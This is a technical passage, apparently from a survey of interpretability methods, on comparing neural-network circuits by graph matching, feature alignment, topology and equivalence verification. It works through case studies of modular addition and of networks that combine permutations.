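The graph edit distance between two circuits is the lowest total penalty for the insertions, deletions and changes that turn one into the other. Any such series of edits matches the nodes it keeps to nodes of the second circuit and leaves the rest unmatched. Finding the edit distance therefore means finding the best matching, with an added penalty for each unmatched node. If the edits may only add or remove edges, with a penalty of 1 each, the edit distance is the minimum of the objective above. *A Comparative Study of Graph Matching Algorithms in Computer Vision* (2022) proves that the version with unmatched nodes and quadratic assignment can each be translated into the other in polynomial time, so allowing unmatched nodes doesn't make the problem easy.

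The usual way to match circuits of different sizes is to add null nodes, which have no edges, to the smaller one. The researcher then has to set a penalty for leaving a node unmatched. If the penalty is too low, the program leaves nodes that are hard to match unmatched, and if it is too high, the program pairs unrelated nodes.

A small edit distance doesn't mean that two circuits compute the same thing. Suppose every edit adds 1 to the distance. Turning the parallel two-head circuit from the first section into the sequential one takes four edits (removing two edges and adding two), and the two circuits work in different ways. Splitting a neuron of the three-neuron network also takes four edits (adding one node and two edges, and changing one weight), but the resulting network computes exactly the same function as the original.

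Another option is to let a node divide its match among several partners. The Gromov–Wasserstein distance does this by minimising

Σ (D₁(i, k) − D₂(j, l))² π(i, j) π(k, l),

where D₁ and D₂ hold the distances between items within each network and π(i, j) is the share of item i matched to item j. If every share is all or nothing, this is the matching objective again, with distances in place of weights. Gao, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations*, use it to compare layers of different widths. They don't apply it to circuits.

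### Matching by activations

The problem becomes much easier if the score for pairing two nodes doesn't depend on any other pair. Ainsworth and colleagues run both networks on the same inputs, record every unit's activity, and look for the pairing within each layer that makes the activities most alike. This is a linear assignment problem, which exact methods such as the Hungarian algorithm solve in about n³ steps for n units per layer (*iGraphMatch*, 2021).

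Suppose that units 1, 2 and 3 of one network have these correlations with units a, b and c of another:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

There are six possible pairings:

- 1a, 2b, 3c: 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.9
- 1a, 2c, 3b: 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.5
- 1b, 2a, 3c: 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.3
- 1b, 2c, 3a: 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.2
- 1c, 2a, 3b: 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.3
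- 1c, 2b, 3a: 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.6

Unit 1 and a have the highest correlation in the table, but the best pairing does not match them because a is the only good partner for unit 2. Taking the highest correlation first would give a total of only 1.9.

Networks with thousands of units have too many pairings to list, but a short proof can show that one is the best. Suppose the rows have the numeric labels 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, and the columns have 0.1, 0 and 0. Every correlation in the table is at most its row label plus its column label. A complete pairing uses each row and column once, so its total is at most the sum of all six labels, 2.3, and no pairing can beat one that reaches this total. The Hungarian algorithm produces such labels as it runs, so anyone can check its answer quickly.

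### Matching by weights

Activation matching ignores the weights. Weight matching instead tries to minimise the difference in weights over all layers at once, which is the NP-hard problem above. Git Re-Basin, by Ainsworth and colleagues, fixes the order of the neurons in every layer except one. Finding the best order for that layer is then a linear assignment problem, because the neurons in the adjacent layers are already matched. The program solves this problem for one layer after another until the matching stops changing. This takes seconds to minutes, but the final matching may not be the best one.

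Ainsworth and colleagues judged a matching by whether the two networks could be merged. They moved in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and recorded the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises above the average of the two networks' losses. For wide image classifiers trained on a small dataset, the barrier fell to zero. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, it fell by 67 per cent.

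Two networks can merge successfully even when their weights aren't close. Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, found that matching reduced the distance between two networks' weights by only about 7 per cent in two convolutional image networks and by 18 to 20 per cent in two simpler ones. If the weights started out uncorrelated and equally large, a 20 per cent reduction implies a correlation of 0.36 between matched weights, and a 7 per cent reduction implies about 0.14. According to Ito and colleagues, merging works because matching lines up the few directions in each layer that most affect its output. This calls for caution when comparing circuits, because two networks can merge well even though most of their individual edges disagree.

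Git Re-Basin is still in use. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026), for example, uses it to put networks' neurons in a common order before training a model to generate new weights. For transformers, however, reordering isn't enough. Theus and colleagues also rotate the residual stream, and they match attention heads by comparing the products of their query and key weights and of their value and output weights, which don't depend on the basis inside each head. They trained two small GPT-2-style models separately and measured the loss barrier between them:

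| Method | Loss barrier |
|---|---|
| No matching | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 4.04 |
| Learned matching, permutations only | 1.58 |
| Weight matching | 1.57 |
| Learned matching with a rotation | 0.41 |

The learned methods adjust the matching to lower the merged model's loss. The best method kept almost the same pairing of heads and neurons that weight matching had found, and nearly all the improvement came from a better rotation. Theus and colleagues also aligned image transformers of different widths, using a rotation that places the narrower residual stream inside the wider one.

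### How many neurons have a counterpart

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, measured how often single neurons recur. They ran 100 million tokens through five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds and found each neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other models. As a baseline, they replaced the other model's neurons with random mixtures of neurons from the same layer. They called a neuron universal if its average correlation exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5.

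Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium, or about 1.3 per cent, passed the test for universality. The share was similar in Pythia-160M but higher, at 4.2 per cent, in GPT-2 Small. Many universal neurons had a clear role, such as responding to one letter of the alphabet or to a comma in the previous token.

The cut-off of 0.5 is arbitrary, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, and it strongly affects the result. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 Small at three points in training. At the last point, 11.3 per cent of neurons passed a cut-off of 0.4, 5.7 per cent passed 0.5 and 2.4 per cent passed 0.6. Even at 0.4, nearly nine in ten neurons had no counterpart. An assignment algorithm would still give each of them a partner, so a matching of neurons has to include a measure of how well each pair matches.

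### Matching sparse features

The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) seem a better unit, but they depend on the SAE's random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of the same model and matched their features with the Hungarian algorithm. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines what activates it, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. A feature counted as shared if matching by either direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The SAEs shared 42 per cent of their features on Pythia-160M, and larger SAEs shared 30 per cent on Llama 3 8B. Differences between networks can't explain these mismatches, because both SAEs were trained on the same network.

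The unmatched features may matter less than their number suggests. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. Most features came back in nearly every run, while a smaller group almost never did. Removing these unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features also spanned nearly the same subspace in every run, so the SAEs seem to divide the same subspace in different ways. For these features, comparing whole subspaces makes more sense than pairing individual features.

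Whether two features count as a good match also depends on the similarity measure. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) proves that two features can have identical decoder directions but never be active together, or always be active together but have perpendicular directions. To handle features that split, the paper uses optimal transport, which divides a feature among several partners. If a feature splits into two equally strong parts that are active on different inputs, its activity has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each part. If it splits into four, the similarity is 0.5. A cut-off of 0.7 would therefore match the whole feature to each half but not to any quarter.

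A stricter test is whether matched features do the same thing. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed a feature from a vision model, separately removed its match from another SAE, and compared the two changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Between 12 and 70 per cent of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and SAE size.

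Li also gives a formula for the same error at the layer where the features are removed:

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine similarity of the decoder directions, ρ is that of the features' activity, and r is the ratio of their strengths. For given c and ρ, the lowest possible error is 1 − (cρ)². A pair with c = 0.7 therefore has an error of at least 0.51 even if the two features are always active together. A cut-off of 0.7 is too loose if the goal is to show that two features have the same effect.

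### Rotating instead of relabelling

The coordinates of the residual stream are poor nodes to match, because a rotation can mix them without changing the model's output. The remedy is to find a rotation R that brings one network's activations as close as possible to the other's on the same inputs. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Like activation matching, it has an exact solution, which a singular value decomposition gives directly.

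*Polymorphism Is Rotation* applies this to a two-layer transformer that tracks nested brackets and to nine training runs of Pythia-70m. The test uses an SAE trained on one run to reconstruct the activations of another, before and after the rotation. In the table, an explained variance of 1 means perfect reconstruction and 0 means no better than always predicting the average. The correlations compare each feature's activity in the two runs.

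| Measure | Model | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | Two-layer transformer | Negative | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Explained variance | Pythia-70m | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Correlation of feature activity | Two-layer transformer | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.27 to 0.74 |
| Correlation of feature activity | Pythia-70m | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

In Pythia, the rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. They were no closer to permutations than random rotations are, so reordering the coordinates could not have aligned the networks.

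The reconstruction scores overstate the agreement. On the two-layer transformer, the SAE scored 0.94 to 0.98 on random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. A high score after rotation may therefore show only that the two sets of activations have similar means and covariances. The correlations of feature activity are a better test of whether the features agree. These correlations rise a great deal, but in Pythia only 15 to 51 per cent of features have a correlation above 0.5, depending on the layer.

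The agreement is even weaker for weights and mechanisms. For the two-layer transformer, *Polymorphism Is Rotation* searches over reorderings, rescalings and rotations together, with tolerances fixed in advance. The largest mean squared difference in any weight matrix was 0.26 to 0.30, against a tolerance of 0.001. The effects of removing each component correlated at 0.52 to 0.69 between runs, below the required 0.99. Three of the four pairs of models still passed the test of behaviour, so aligned representations and matching outputs are not enough to establish a matching circuit.

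### Null baselines

Matching algorithms return the best pairs they can find even when the networks have nothing in common, and the best of many candidates can be similar by chance. In 64 dimensions, the closest of 512 random directions to a given direction has a cosine similarity to it of about 0.4. With 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the figure is about 0.15. A cut-off of 0.5 is therefore much less strict for a small model than for a large one.

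The baseline should keep everything about the comparison except the correspondence being tested. The random mixtures used by Gurnee and colleagues preserve the information in a layer but destroy its individual neurons. Li matched features to SAEs with random decoder directions, and also shuffled the matches among trained features. No pair passed in either case, so chance is unlikely to explain why 12 to 70 per cent of real matches passed. For whole circuits, a natural baseline is an untrained network with the same architecture. If a trained circuit matches the untrained network almost as well as it matches another trained circuit, the match between the trained circuits mostly reflects the architecture. A circuit for an unrelated task is a harder baseline, because training gives all circuits some features in common.

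### What a matching certifies

Anyone can check a matching, just as they can check an exact mapping. To check a matching, they count the edges it preserves and the nodes it leaves out, and find the largest difference between corresponding weights.

For a small network, the weight error also limits the difference in output. Suppose a matching pairs the three-neuron network with another network of the same shape, and no weight differs by more than δ. For inputs between −1 and 1, each hidden value differs by at most 2δ. The absolute values of the outgoing weights add up to 10, so these differences change the output by at most 20δ. The hidden values add up to at most 3 in the original network and 3 + 6δ in the other, so the differences in the outgoing weights add at most δ(3 + 6δ). If δ is 0.01, the outputs differ by at most about 0.23, while the original network's output ranges from −4 to 7.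 Such bounds grow quickly with depth, and a matching that preserves only the wiring gives no bound.

Ainsworth and colleagues state that failing to find a good permutation does not rule out that one exists. Linear assignment is an exception, because its dual solution proves that no other pairing has a higher total score. But this proof applies only to the chosen scores, such as activation correlations, and not to how the nodes are connected.

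### Filtering by fingerprint, confirming by matching

Fingerprints can supply the missing proof that no good matching exists. Requiring equal fingerprints is too strict for extracted circuits, but for some fingerprints, the size of the difference gives a lower bound on the matching error. The simplest such fingerprint is the sorted list of node degrees. Adding or removing an edge changes two degrees by 1 each, so if two sorted lists differ by a total of D, every matching has at least D/2 mismatched edges.

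The undirected spectrum gives another bound. By a theorem of Hoffman and Wielandt, the squared differences between two graphs' sorted eigenvalues add up to at most ‖W₁ − PW₂Pᵀ‖² for any P. The sum is about 4.69 for circuit A, whose AND units read inputs around a ring, and circuit B, whose AND units come in pairs that read the same inputs. Each mismatched edge adds 2 to the objective, because an undirected table lists every edge twice, so at least three edges must be mismatched. Both circuits have 12 edges, so the number of mismatches is even, and therefore at least four.

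Matching nodes by their names in the original table gives four mismatches, because unit 2 reads x3 in A but x1 in B, and unit 4 reads x1 in A but x3 in B. The fingerprint rules out any matching with fewer, so the fingerprint and this matching together prove that the distance is exactly four, which neither could prove alone.

For a large collection, this suggests a procedure:

1. Choose a tolerance, such as the largest acceptable number of mismatched edges, using repeated extractions from one network as a guide.
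2. Compute the fingerprints of every circuit once.
3. Discard each pair whose lower bound exceeds the tolerance.
4. Search for a matching for each remaining pair, and accept the pair if the matching is within the tolerance.
5. Record the other pairs as undecided.

Filtering pairs by their spectra first can save a lot of computing time. At a billion steps per second, one linear assignment with 500 nodes takes about an eighth of a second. A search with 100 random starts and 20 assignments per start would take about four minutes, so comparing every pair among 1,000 circuits would take about four years. Computing 1,000 spectra takes a few minutes. If 1 per cent of pairs pass the filter, searching those pairs takes about two weeks.

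Li's experiments come closest to testing such a procedure on real networks, though they matched single features instead of circuits. They used a rule that takes little compute and compares what two features add at their own layer to predict whether the pair would pass the full output test. In the first set of tests, this rule was wrong for at most 1.3 per cent of pairs, while a rule based only on the features' directions was wrong for up to 3.4 per cent. Both rules are statistical predictions, so they can discard pairs that would pass the full test. The degree and spectral bounds never discard a pair whose wiring is within the tolerance, but they can discard circuits that compute the same function with different wiring.

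## Modular addition as a test case for circuit sameness

Judging whether two networks contain the same circuit is easier when researchers already know how each network works. They nearly do for modular addition, a task that small networks learn perfectly. Several groups have reverse-engineered such networks since 2023, but they disagree about whether the networks all use the same algorithm.

### The task and the Fourier algorithm

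Modular addition gives the remainder after dividing a + b by n. For example, 8 + 7 is 3 modulo 12, as on a 12-hour clock. The network receives a and b as tokens and outputs n logits, the highest of which must be the one for the correct answer.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 pairs for n = 113 and worked out its method from the weights. It places the numbers on a circle and adds their angles. For a frequency k, with w = 2πk/n, the steps are:

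1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these values according to two trigonometric identities: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output weights give each possible answer c the logit cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer.

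On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30°, so 8 becomes (−0.5, −0.87) and 7 becomes (−0.87, −0.5). The first identity gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The point (0, 1) is at 90°, which is three hours. The correct answer, 3, gets a logit of 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 get 0.87, and 9 gets −1.

For n = 113, a single frequency gives the right answer a logit of 1 and the runner-up 0.998, so the network adds up the logits from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With equal weights, the right answer would score 5 and the numbers on either side of it about −2. Nanda and colleagues found that cosines at these five frequencies explain 95 per cent of the variance in the logits. Removing any one of the five from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 per cent.

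Another training run may learn different frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) proves that in a two-layer network, the frequency with the largest initial magnitude and the best-aligned phases grows exponentially faster than competing frequencies, so the random starting weights influence which frequency dominates.

### Clock and pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this algorithm the clock and described a second one, the pizza. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with uniform attention. Uniform attention can add the two embeddings but can't do the multiplication that the clock requires.

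The pizza algorithm uses the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoints of 8 and 7, 9 and 6, and 10 and 5 all lie in the direction of 7.5, while the midpoint of 1 and 2 lies in the opposite direction. All pairs with the same sum modulo 12 have midpoints on one line through the centre, and each sum has its own line. To find the line, the network has to treat opposite directions as equal, which it can do with absolute values because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

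The resulting logit is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)). The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is 0.97 for 8 and 7 but only 0.26 for 10 and 5. It is 0 for both 9 and 3 and 8 and 2, so a single circle gives these two pairs the same logits even though their sums differ. The network compensates by using several circles with different frequencies.

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to distinguish the algorithms. Gradient symmetricity is the average cosine similarity between a logit's gradients with respect to the two embeddings, and it should be close to 1 for the pizza algorithm. Distance irrelevance is the average spread of the correct logit among pairs with the same a − b, divided by its spread over all pairs. It should be low for the pizza algorithm because that algorithm's logits depend on a − b.

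| Measure | Uniform attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy using only three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the uniform-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in its logits and the clock formula 75 per cent. They also mixed uniform and ordinary attention in different proportions, and found a sharp transition from pizzas to clocks as the share of ordinary attention rose. But the type of attention doesn't fully determine the algorithm, because after several attempts they trained a wide transformer with ordinary attention that met their criteria for a pizza.

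Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers, and between 6 and 12 per cent of the deeper ones, arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the study of those networks' algorithms for later work. They concluded that networks can learn qualitatively different algorithms even for a simple task.

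A graph invariant of the bare wiring can't settle whether two networks use the same algorithm, because networks with the same algorithm can use very different numbers of neurons. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained fully connected networks on addition modulo 31 and changed only how evenly the learning signal was spread over the neurons in the first hidden layer. The effective number of neurons, calculated from their outgoing weights, rose from about 154 to 254 out of 256. Checks of the networks' frequencies and logits indicated that both versions used the same Fourier algorithm. In a layer of 2,048 neurons, the effective numbers were 332 and 2,046.

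### One abstract algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are two implementations of one algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us find a sum modulo 12 from its remainders modulo 3 and 4. For example, 8 + 7 has remainder 0 modulo 3 and remainder 3 modulo 4, and the only number from 0 to 11 with both remainders is 3. Each remainder restricts the answer to a coset, a set of evenly spaced numbers, and the answer is the only number in both cosets.

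A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to use, so McCracken and colleagues define approximate cosets. With n = 13, a wave of frequency 5 is highest at 0, next highest at 5 and 8, and then at 3 and 10. These numbers are neighbours if we count in steps of 8 modulo 13. A neuron that follows this wave is active on a group of such neighbours, called an approximate coset. Neurons with different frequencies together narrow down the answer.

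McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of n. By their formula, when n = 59, four random frequencies give at least an even chance that the right answer beats every other by more than a tenth of its own score. When n = 5,900, eight are enough.

Tests of the account covered MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, prime and composite n, and many training settings. In the first layer, simple waves in a and b closely fitted the neurons' inputs, and in many settings, replacing neurons with fitted waves left accuracy at 100 per cent. The number of frequencies grew logarithmically, as predicted. For n = 66, which is composite, networks of every architecture tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets.

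McCracken and colleagues accept that the circuits differ in detail, comparing them to two programs for breadth-first search, one using a linked list and the other a queue. However, they prove that any first-layer neuron following such a wave is active on an approximate coset. So once we know that the neurons follow these waves, finding approximate cosets is no further evidence that two networks share an algorithm.

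Their analysis also shows that whether two networks are isomorphic can depend on whether the inputs are anchored. If n is prime, multiplying every number by a suitable constant d modulo n turns a wave of any non-zero frequency into one of frequency 1. The renamed task is still modular addition, because d(a + b) = da + db. Two networks that each use one frequency, but not the same one, can therefore become isomorphic if we rename their inputs and outputs together, but not if those names are fixed.

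### Comparing the shapes of representations

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the clock doesn't occur naturally in practice. They study the input to each first-layer neuron before ReLU, which is close to cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ) for some phases φ and ψ. With these values for all neurons of one frequency as coordinates, each of the 3,481 pairs (a, b) for n = 59 is a point. They prove that the points form a flat disc if φ = ψ for every neuron, like the midpoints in the pizza algorithm. If the two phases are independent, the points form a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) in four dimensions. Neither shape is the circle that the clock would need at this stage.

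Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues first examined a clock and a pizza that Zhong and colleagues had published. Both gave discs, with two dimensions explaining more than 99 per cent of the variance. They then trained one-hidden-layer networks with four architectures: the two kinds of attention, an MLP that adds the embeddings, and an MLP that receives them side by side. (The main text gives 703 as the total number of networks, and the appendix gives it as the number per architecture.)

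For each neuron, they recorded which pair (a, b) activated it most. They then compared the distributions of these pairs across architectures using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that is 0 when two distributions are identical. The distance between the two kinds of attention was 0.02 to 0.03, which is small but statistically significant. The distance between either of them and the side-by-side MLP was 0.17 to 0.21.

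For deeper networks, they compared Betti numbers. As with graphs, β₀ counts a shape's separate pieces and β₁ counts its independent loops, while β₂ counts its enclosed hollow spaces.

| Shape | β₀ | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A finite set of points has no loops, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used persistent homology. It connects points within a certain distance of each other, gradually increases that distance, and records when each hole appears and fills in. Holes that last over a wide range of distances probably belong to the underlying shape, and short-lived ones are probably noise.

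They trained 100 networks for each architecture at each depth from one to three layers. In the first layer, both kinds of attention and the adding MLP mostly gave discs, while the side-by-side MLP gave a torus. In later layers, both kinds of attention and the adding MLP gave discs or circles, and the side-by-side MLP gave circles.

This is strong evidence against a pure clock, because a disc and a circle have different Betti numbers. It suggests that attention does less of the multiplication than the clock account requires. It is also consistent with what Nanda and colleagues measured, since they found cos(w(a + b)) in the neurons' activity after ReLU, and ReLU can help produce it from a disc.

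The two kinds of network still aren't identical. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that a few neurons in the ordinary-attention networks also receive a clock-like term. When they recomputed gradient symmetricity over all possible inputs and answers, neither it nor distance irrelevance always separated the two kinds of attention. But the maximum mean discrepancy between the two kinds of network on gradient symmetricity was 0.77, which is large for networks that supposedly do the same thing.

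### What Betti numbers leave out

Betti numbers describe a shape and don't change when it is bent or stretched. Like incomplete graph invariants, they can prove that two shapes differ but not that they are the same. They don't measure size or dimension, so a disc has the same Betti numbers as a single point. They also don't depend on which input lies at which point or what later layers do with it.

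Suppose one network adds modulo 59 and another subtracts. The first represents each pair (a, b) by the point at angle w(a + b) on a circle, and the second by the point at angle w(a − b). Over all pairs, both produce the same 59 points, so every measure of the shape is the same for both. But the networks give the same answer only when b = 0, which is 59 of the 3,481 pairs. A torus gives even less information about the operation, because it keeps a and b separate, so a later layer could compute any function of them.

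Unequal Betti numbers are also less reliable when they come from data, because persistent homology can miss a small hole. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues checked by hand some cases in which the logits seemed to form a disc, and found a missed hole in every one. The circle that a pure clock needs has a large hole, so a missed hole is less likely to explain the discs in the first layer.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also count the torus and the disc as one class, despite their different Betti numbers, because adding pairs of the torus's coordinates gives the disc. This addition loses information. On a 12-hour clock, it sends the pairs (9, 3) and (8, 2) to the same point, while they are separate points on the torus. The case for a shared algorithm therefore depends on the broader description that every network maps a torus to a circle by some route, not on equal Betti numbers.

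### The dispute over permutations

A similar dispute concerns the matrix-multiplying algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues reported in networks trained to combine two permutations (reorderings) of five objects. The Fourier algorithm is a special case where the matrices are rotations. In their main network, the predictions from two families of matrices explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits. Removing the neurons' component for the product matrix in the larger family raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

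*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the set-up with 128 networks for permutations of five objects and 100 for permutations of six, and reached a different conclusion. Nearly every neuron took only a few values, one for each coset of some subgroup of the permutations. In one type of circuit, a neuron tests a single condition, such as whether applying b and then a moves object 5 to place 1.

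- The neuron receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 from b, depending on whether b moves object 5 to place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5.
- It receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 from a, depending on whether a moves the object in place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 to place 1.

If b moves object 5 to place 2 and a moves place 2 to place 1, the values are −2 and 2. They cancel exactly when the answer to the test is yes. Together, the 25 tests of this kind identify the combined permutation.

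The coset account, unlike the matrix account, predicts that replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help. If all that matters is whether the sum is zero, ReLU loses useful information by turning negative sums into zero. Stander and colleagues made this change, and the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, with accuracy at 100 per cent. They argue that most of the earlier evidence fits cosets equally well, and they found no matrix multiplication except in the simplest case, where the matrices are the numbers 1 and −1.

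In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both accounts had missed. The matrices permute a small set of vectors, and each neuron's weights are built from a pair of these vectors. This connects the matrices to the coset pattern, because a neuron's input from one permutation depends only on where that permutation sends one of the vectors.

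Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by turning it into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a given network. The program is about three times faster than trying every input. For 45 per cent of the networks trained on five objects, it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. Two networks with this guarantee must give the same answer on at least 90 per cent of inputs, but the guarantee doesn't show that they compute those answers in the same way.

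### Facts and levels of description

The evidence differs for each of the five senses of "same circuit" from the first section:

| Sense | Modular addition | Permutations |
|---|---|---|
| Same labelled graph | Only inputs and outputs have shared names | Only inputs and outputs have shared names |
| Isomorphic graph, with weights | Evidence against: frequencies and neuron counts vary | Evidence against: the families of matrices vary between runs |
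| Same function on all inputs | Same answers at perfect accuracy, but different logits | Same answers at perfect accuracy |
| Same behaviour on the task's inputs | As above, because the task includes every input | As above, because the task includes every input |
| Same algorithm | Yes for McCracken and Moisescu-Pareja and their colleagues; no for Zhong and colleagues | Matrices for Chughtai and colleagues; cosets for Stander and colleagues |

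The disagreement is almost entirely about the last sense, and only part of it is factual. One factual question is whether attention passes a circle or a disc to the next layer, and the measurements favour the disc. Another is whether hidden neurons multiply matrices. The absolute-value test and the results of Wu and colleagues count against the original matrix account as a full explanation.

Whether clocks and pizzas are the same algorithm depends on the level of description. They match if "same algorithm" means combining waves of a few frequencies. The two networks that Zhong and colleagues compared don't match if the logits must also depend on a − b in the same way, and no further measurement of either network would change that.

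The choice of description also affects how we would classify circuits in the permutation networks. Stander and colleagues found neurons that use the cosets of the same subgroup in different runs but correspond to different families of matrices. Sorting circuits by cosets would put these runs together, but sorting by matrices would not.

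## Tests that compare computations instead of graphs

For addition modulo 113, a program can check whether two networks always give the same answer by running both on all 12,769 pairs of numbers. Most tasks have far too many inputs for that. A circuit with 100 input bits has about 10³⁰ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

### The cost of an exact answer

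If two Boolean circuits compute different functions, a single input on which their outputs differ proves it. For example, when x1 and x2 are 1 and the other inputs are 0, circuit A from the earlier sections outputs 1 and circuit B outputs 2. Nobody knows how to prove equivalence that briefly for every pair of equivalent circuits. Circuit equivalence is coNP-complete, which means that a computer can check the proof of a "no" answer in polynomial time and that no other problem with this property is harder.

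Testing whether two circuits are equivalent is hard because such a test could also solve satisfiability, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. A circuit that evaluates the formula is equivalent to a circuit that always outputs 0 exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula, so a polynomial-time test for equivalence would mean that P = NP.

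Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that deciding whether two ReLU networks compute the same function is in P for networks with one hidden layer and coNP-complete for any fixed number of hidden layers greater than one.

The algorithm for one hidden layer is simple enough to run by hand. Each neuron bends the function along one fold, where the neuron's input is zero. Across the fold, the slope changes by the neuron's outgoing weight times the Euclidean norm of its incoming weights. Two networks that compute the same function must have the same total change along every fold. If they do, the difference between them has no folds, so it is a linear function plus a constant. With n inputs, if this difference is zero at n + 1 points that don't all lie on one hyperplane, it is zero everywhere.

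The three-neuron network from the first section and its copy, in which neurons 2a and 2b replace neuron 2, both have folds along x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 and x₁ = x₂. The outgoing weights on the second fold are 5 in the original and 2 + 3 in the copy, and the remaining neurons are identical, so the slope changes by the same amount across each fold in both networks. Both also output 0 at (0, 0), −1 at (1, 0) and 5 at (0, 1). They therefore agree on every input, although their graphs have different numbers of nodes.

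A network with two hidden layers can encode a logical formula. Stargalla and colleagues give each clause a first-layer neuron that outputs 1 if an assignment breaks the clause and 0 if it satisfies it. Other first-layer neurons penalise inputs that are not close to 0 or 1. A single second-layer neuron then gives a positive output only near assignments that satisfy the whole formula. If no assignment satisfies it, the network outputs 0 everywhere, so checking whether the network is equivalent to one that always outputs 0 determines whether the formula is satisfiable.

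This construction also shows how badly random testing can fail. With 30 variables and one satisfying assignment, the network's output is nonzero on less than one part in 10⁴⁴ of the inputs between 0 and 1, so it would almost certainly match the zero function on billions of random inputs.

Gegenfurtner and colleagues found a polynomial-time test for some three-layer networks. The test works only with both generic weights and a bottleneck in the layer widths, and they show that the problem is coNP-hard without either condition.

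Accepting approximate equality doesn't make the problem easier in the worst case. Two networks are ε-equivalent on a set of inputs if their outputs differ by less than ε on every input in the set. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that deciding this is coNP-complete. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) proves the same for top-1 equivalence, which requires only that both networks always give their highest score to the same answer.

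### What verification tools can settle

Software can still prove that many particular pairs of networks are equivalent. Teuber and colleagues built VeryDiff, which compares a network with a modified copy, such as a pruned one, over a bounded region of inputs.

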